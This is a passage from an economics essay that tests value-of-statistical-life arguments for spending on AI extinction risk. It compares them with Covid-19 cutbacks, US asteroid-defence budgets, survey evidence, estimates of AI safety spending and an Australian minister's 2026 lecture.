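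Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface and most of an appendix, and had AI agents write the rest. In the preface, he warns that the paper's result about blocking AI is incorrect as written but holds if extinction risk is left out. The model gives extinction a utility of zero and every positive level of consumption a negative utility, so the household would prefer extinction to any amount of money. The result is useful only for thinking about lost income.

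In the paper's example, the household starts with 70% of all consumption, and each year there is a 1% chance of a singularity that raises total consumption by half. If one happens, the household has a 70% chance of receiving everything, which would more than double its consumption. Otherwise, its share halves and its consumption falls by a quarter. AI development passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because total consumption rises in both cases, so the winners could compensate the losers.

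Yet the household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to block the AI. If it could buy the private shares, it could secure the same 50% gain in both cases and would no longer want to block the AI. The household therefore objects because compensation isn't guaranteed, not because it dislikes growth.

The example works only if people are very cautious. It uses a curvature of 10, far above the values of 1 to 3 in most of Jones's calculations. With extinction removed and the other numbers unchanged, the household would give up 1% of its consumption to block the AI only if the curvature were above about 9, or above about 5 if blocking were free. The threshold is lower when the possible loss is larger. In the paper's extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold but an unlucky household's consumption falls by half. With the same 70% chance of being lucky, the household would block the AI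 at a curvature above about 2.7 if blocking were free.

A government could deal with this problem by sharing the gains. In the extreme case, if it taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% and wasted more than a quarter of the money, the unlucky household would still end up with 3.5 times its original consumption, instead of half. The government could promise this in advance and pay only if the singularity happened. Extinction would leave nobody to tax or pay, so people would need to receive any compensation for that risk beforehand, or in the futures where humanity survived.

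## Do governments and citizens pay what the sum recommends?

By the VSL sums, present people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction, but governments spend far less than that. The US spends roughly $1 million on asteroid defence for each American life the spending can be expected to save, while its official VSL is $10 million or more. One estimate puts worldwide spending on reducing existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million in 2024. The response to the Covid-19 pandemic is the main example of a society giving up a large sum for safety.

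### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones opens his case for spending on AI safety with the pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, and people cut back economic activity so much that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. He puts the death rate at around 0.3%, although 1.3 million deaths is closer to 0.4% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

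Jones himself gives reasons for caution. The pandemic was short, whereas his AI programme would run for ten years, and he writes that there is "little sense" that losing 4% of GDP was optimal. Yet in his conclusion he treats the loss as money well spent.

Another problem is that the 0.3% covers people who died despite the cutbacks. Whether Americans paid what the valuation recommends depends on how many deaths the cutbacks prevented, which the 4% loss of GDP doesn't tell us. That loss was about $3,400 per person, so if the cutbacks prevented a million deaths, each life saved cost about $1.1 million. Most victims were old and lost about 14.5 years each, by Hall and colleagues' estimate. At the $250,000 per year of life in Jones's growth model, each life was worth about $3.6 million. Americans therefore paid less than a third of the recommended amount if they prevented a million deaths, and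 the full amount if they prevented about 310,000.

Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, and that a government paying for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. If an AI accident could kill everyone, a country that pays to prevent it protects the whole world equally. What Americans gave up to save some American lives may therefore be weak evidence of what they would spend to save all lives everywhere.

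### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

Chevalier therefore looks at asteroid defence, which shares both features with AI risk. A large enough asteroid could cause extinction, and a country that deflects one protects everybody. In 2005, Congress required NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but at first provided little money for the search. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office and Congress funded DART, a mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022.

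She takes the yearly chance of an impact that could end civilisation as 1 in 700,000, and the chance of one that could destroy a city as 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the city-killer risk:

1/700,000 + 2% × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year.

Her rough guess is that NASA's work has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that cuts the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,100 lives in expectation among 340 million Americans. She generously puts the cost at $3 billion, so the country paid about $0.75 million per life. By comparison, Jones values an average American's remaining life ten years from now at $7.5 million.

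Chevalier's calculation mistakenly multiplies the whole risk by the entire US population, although about two-fifths of that risk comes from asteroids that would destroy only a city. Without these smaller asteroids, the expected number of lives saved falls to about 2,400 and the price per life rises to about $1.2 million. Including them would hardly change that price, even if each one killed a million people. If the larger asteroids killed only half of all Americans, the price would double to about $2.5 million, still a third of Jones's value.

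Chevalier lists other reasons why the true figure could be higher. NASA may have expected less from DART than it achieved, and the calculation leaves out some of the cost of continued monitoring. Her estimate also assumes constant returns to scale, so that each further dollar would reduce the risk by as much as the last. Someone who buys a coat for $50 values it at $50 or more, and might have paid $500. We can infer the buyer's limit from the price only if they could have bought more at the same price and chose not to. If DART was a bargain that nobody could repeat, the $3 billion is very weak evidence of how much Americans value their lives.

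One assumption makes the figure too high. Chevalier counts only ten years of lower risk from the work, though she thinks the reduction is permanent. Counting 30 years would triple the estimated number of lives saved, before accounting for discounting and the cost of upkeep.

Annual budgets are also far below what the sum recommends. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes an estimate that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity had only a generation left. The actual budget that year was $150 million. The recommended amount looks too high for the United States alone. On Chevalier's probabilities, removing all risk of a civilisation-ending impact would save about 490 American lives a year in expectation, worth $4.9 billion at $10 million each. But the 2025 budget of roughly $300 million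 is still a sixteenth of that.

Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person as the United States, roughly in line with its lower VSLs. Other countries spend almost nothing. Counting all of the roughly 8 billion people whom NASA's work protects from the largest asteroids lowers the price per life to around $50,000.

### Public support for asteroid defence

Americans don't seem to regard asteroid defence as a waste of money. In 2023, the Pew Research Center asked 10,329 randomly selected adults from its online panel what NASA should do, according to Universe Today. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* reports that 60% called monitoring asteroids "a top priority", and respondents could say the same of other goals. Chevalier overstates this result by writing that 60% thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Another 30% gave monitoring a lower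 priority, and Chevalier reports that only 9% thought NASA should not do it.

Monitoring asteroids still came first among the goals in the survey. Only 12% of respondents gave top priority to sending astronauts to explore the moon, and 11% to sending them to Mars. NASA's budget that year included more than $5.4 billion for the Artemis moon programme and $138 million for planetary defence. This is some evidence that the budget doesn't follow the public's wishes, but the respondents did not have to say how much they would pay. Melamed and Rao (2023), in *Popular Impact*, complain that the data on public support for planetary defence are limited, come almost entirely from the United States, and ignore how a mission would work.

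### Does low spending refute the valuation?

Chevalier considers several explanations for the low spending. People may truly regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case adding up VSLs overstates what they want. Or they may be willing to pay a lot but have trouble understanding very small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. Countries may also hold back in the hope that others will pay.

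Free riding explains Europe's spending better than America's. Chevalier's $0.75 million figure ignores the benefit to foreigners, so even a selfish United States should keep spending until saving the next American life costs $7.5 million. Almost no one else is paying, so the United States has little to free ride on.

Difficulty with small probabilities is a more plausible explanation. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which players spent resources to reduce a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing their whole accumulated bonus. They divided their spending badly, even though they played 100 rounds and the risks were far larger than a 1-in-700,000 chance of an asteroid impact. Losing a bonus is not much like dying, so the experiment is better evidence of how people handle probabilities than of how much they value survival.

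Blaming low spending on confusion about small risks also weakens the value of a statistical life (VSL), which wage studies estimate from the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs. Workers who misjudge those small risks will not reveal how they trade money against safety. Anyone who gives this explanation needs to show why the same confusion doesn't distort the wage studies.

Low spending on its own does not refute the valuation, because the VSL measures what individuals would pay, while a budget reflects what politicians decide. American agencies use the VSL mainly to judge regulations, and Congress can set NASA's budget without showing that the next dollar would fail a cost-benefit test. But Jones can't treat every low budget as proof of underinvestment, because then no amount of spending could count against his valuation.

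A participant in the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. The participant doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but thinks the sum reflects a "latent desire" that governments will increasingly act on as the evidence of danger grows. If the evidence became much stronger and spending hardly changed, the valuation would be harder to defend.

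Spending on AI risk may also be low because many people don't believe the risk is as high as 1%. NASA can use asteroid counts and orbits to calculate the chance of an impact, while the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on judgment. Chevalier asks how the public could tell whether officials are spending enough when the probability is subjective. She noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

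### What people say when asked

A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they would pay. Shulman and Thornley's programme, for example, would cost each American about $120 a year for ten years. A researcher could describe the programme and the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, then ask whether people would vote for a tax of that size. Everyone would have to pay the tax if it passed, so no one could free ride by voting no.

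No published survey appears to have put such a question about extinction or AI risk to the public. The large percentages in the economics literature come from models. For example, Growiec and Prettner report a willingness to pay 70% of consumption or more to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, which is their calculation of what an imagined person with a given utility function should pay.

The closest evidence is *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. People considered preventing extinction a priority and thought society should devote far more resources to it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people said it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change their minds.

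The 30% threshold fits the VSL sums fairly well. Spread evenly over a century, a 5% risk of extinction is about 0.5% a decade, and a 30% risk is about 3.5%. At the lower rate, the average American is far more likely to die of something else in the next decade. If both risks are equally easy to reduce, someone who cares only about their own survival has good reason to put ordinary health and safety first. They also have good reason to be willing to pay for both. At a VSL of $10 million, removing the 0.5% risk would be worth $50,000 per person by simple multiplication. The threshold is much harder to reconcile with the longtermist view that extinction would be overwhelmingly worse than other disasters.

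Opinion polls on AI have mostly dealt with policy rather than payment. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 which approaches to regulating AI they preferred after hearing the trade-offs. AIPI recruited them from opt-in online panels and weighted the results to match the electorate. Such a poll can measure support for a rule, but a voter who backs strict rules may still object to paying $120 a year.

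Support for safety may also fail to turn into political pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk were the least effective at getting them to act. It recommends campaigning on everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and using the resulting public demand to win rules that also reduce larger risks. If that is right, voters might pay for protection against extinction mainly because they are worried about everyday harms.

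### How much money goes to AI safety

Jones's lowest recommendation is 1% of US GDP a year, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who analysed grant databases, estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on existential risk from AI in 2024, according to DT Next. That is about 0.03% of Jones's figure.

| Yearly spending on AI risk | Amount | Multiple of the 2024 estimate |
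|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate for the world, 2024 | about $100 million | 1 |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme | up to $1 billion | 10 |
| 1% of US GDP | more than $310 billion | 3,100 |

The estimate is about two years old, and grant databases are likely to miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Safety spending is also hard to define, since engineers who make a chatbot follow instructions more reliably are improving a product and may also be reducing a danger. But the uncounted spending would have to be enormous to close the gap with 1% of GDP, which by Lashkari's estimate is about as much as all AI investment in the United States. The gap with Shulman and Thornley's figure is much smaller, and company spending could plausibly fill it.

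We can't turn the $100 million into an implied value of life, as Chevalier does for asteroids, because nobody knows how much it reduced the risk. If it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saved 330 American lives in expectation at about $300,000 each, and more spending that worked as well would look worthwhile. If it had no effect, the current budget is already too high. At a VSL of $10 million, the money would be worth spending for Americans alone if it cut the risk by only about 1 in 33 million.

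Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and he blames the shortfall on competition between AI companies. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses, while its rivals carry on and the danger remains. Each company may also believe that it is more careful than the others and so should stay in the race. He suggests, among other things, taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to fund safety research.

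A tax in one country would not stop companies elsewhere. Chevalier worries that if rich countries pay for safety research, others will let them pay alone. If the United States instead slows its own AI development, poorer countries with more to gain from immediate growth might speed up theirs and undo some of the benefit. Asteroid defence doesn't have this problem, because no country profits from making an impact more likely.

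### The argument reaches politics

The VSL calculations for AI come from academics, but the argument has begun to reach people in government. In May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and junior minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, gave a lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He said that Jones's model can justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight. He also gave Jones's baseline as "above 8 per cent", but that figure is the average of the simulations. He was more careful about Covid-19, saying only that if spending 4% of GDP made sense then, large sums for existential risk should not seem fanciful.

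Most of the lecture was about why societies spend so little. Leigh treats extinction risk as a contest between dangerous capabilities and defences against them. Companies and governments profit or gain strategic advantages from new capabilities, but better defences mostly benefit others, including their rivals. Officials may also underestimate a risk that has no historical record. A politician who prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to, while one who responds to a crisis gets noticed. Voters have little reason to study the subject, since one vote hardly affects a global problem.

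These explanations all work if we count only people alive now, but Leigh's other explanation depends on counting future people. He calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of the people with a stake in preventing it have not been born and can't vote or pay. That could explain why governments spend less than a longtermist would want, but not why they spend less than their own citizens' safety is worth.

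Leigh asked governments to consider how a new technology affects the chance of extinction as well as growth and jobs, but he did not propose a budget and said his aim was not to advocate a single policy. He recommended that a country of Australia's size become excellent in a narrow field, such as cyber security or the evaluation of AI systems, and contribute that expertise to an international network of AI safety institutes.

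Official practice supports only part of the calculation. The US transport and health departments still rely on VSLs, but the Environmental Protection Agency no longer prices the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, because it thought the figures looked too certain. A finance ministry could raise the same objection to pricing AI extinction risk, and with more justification, since the link between air pollution and deaths is far better measured than the link between safety spending and extinction.
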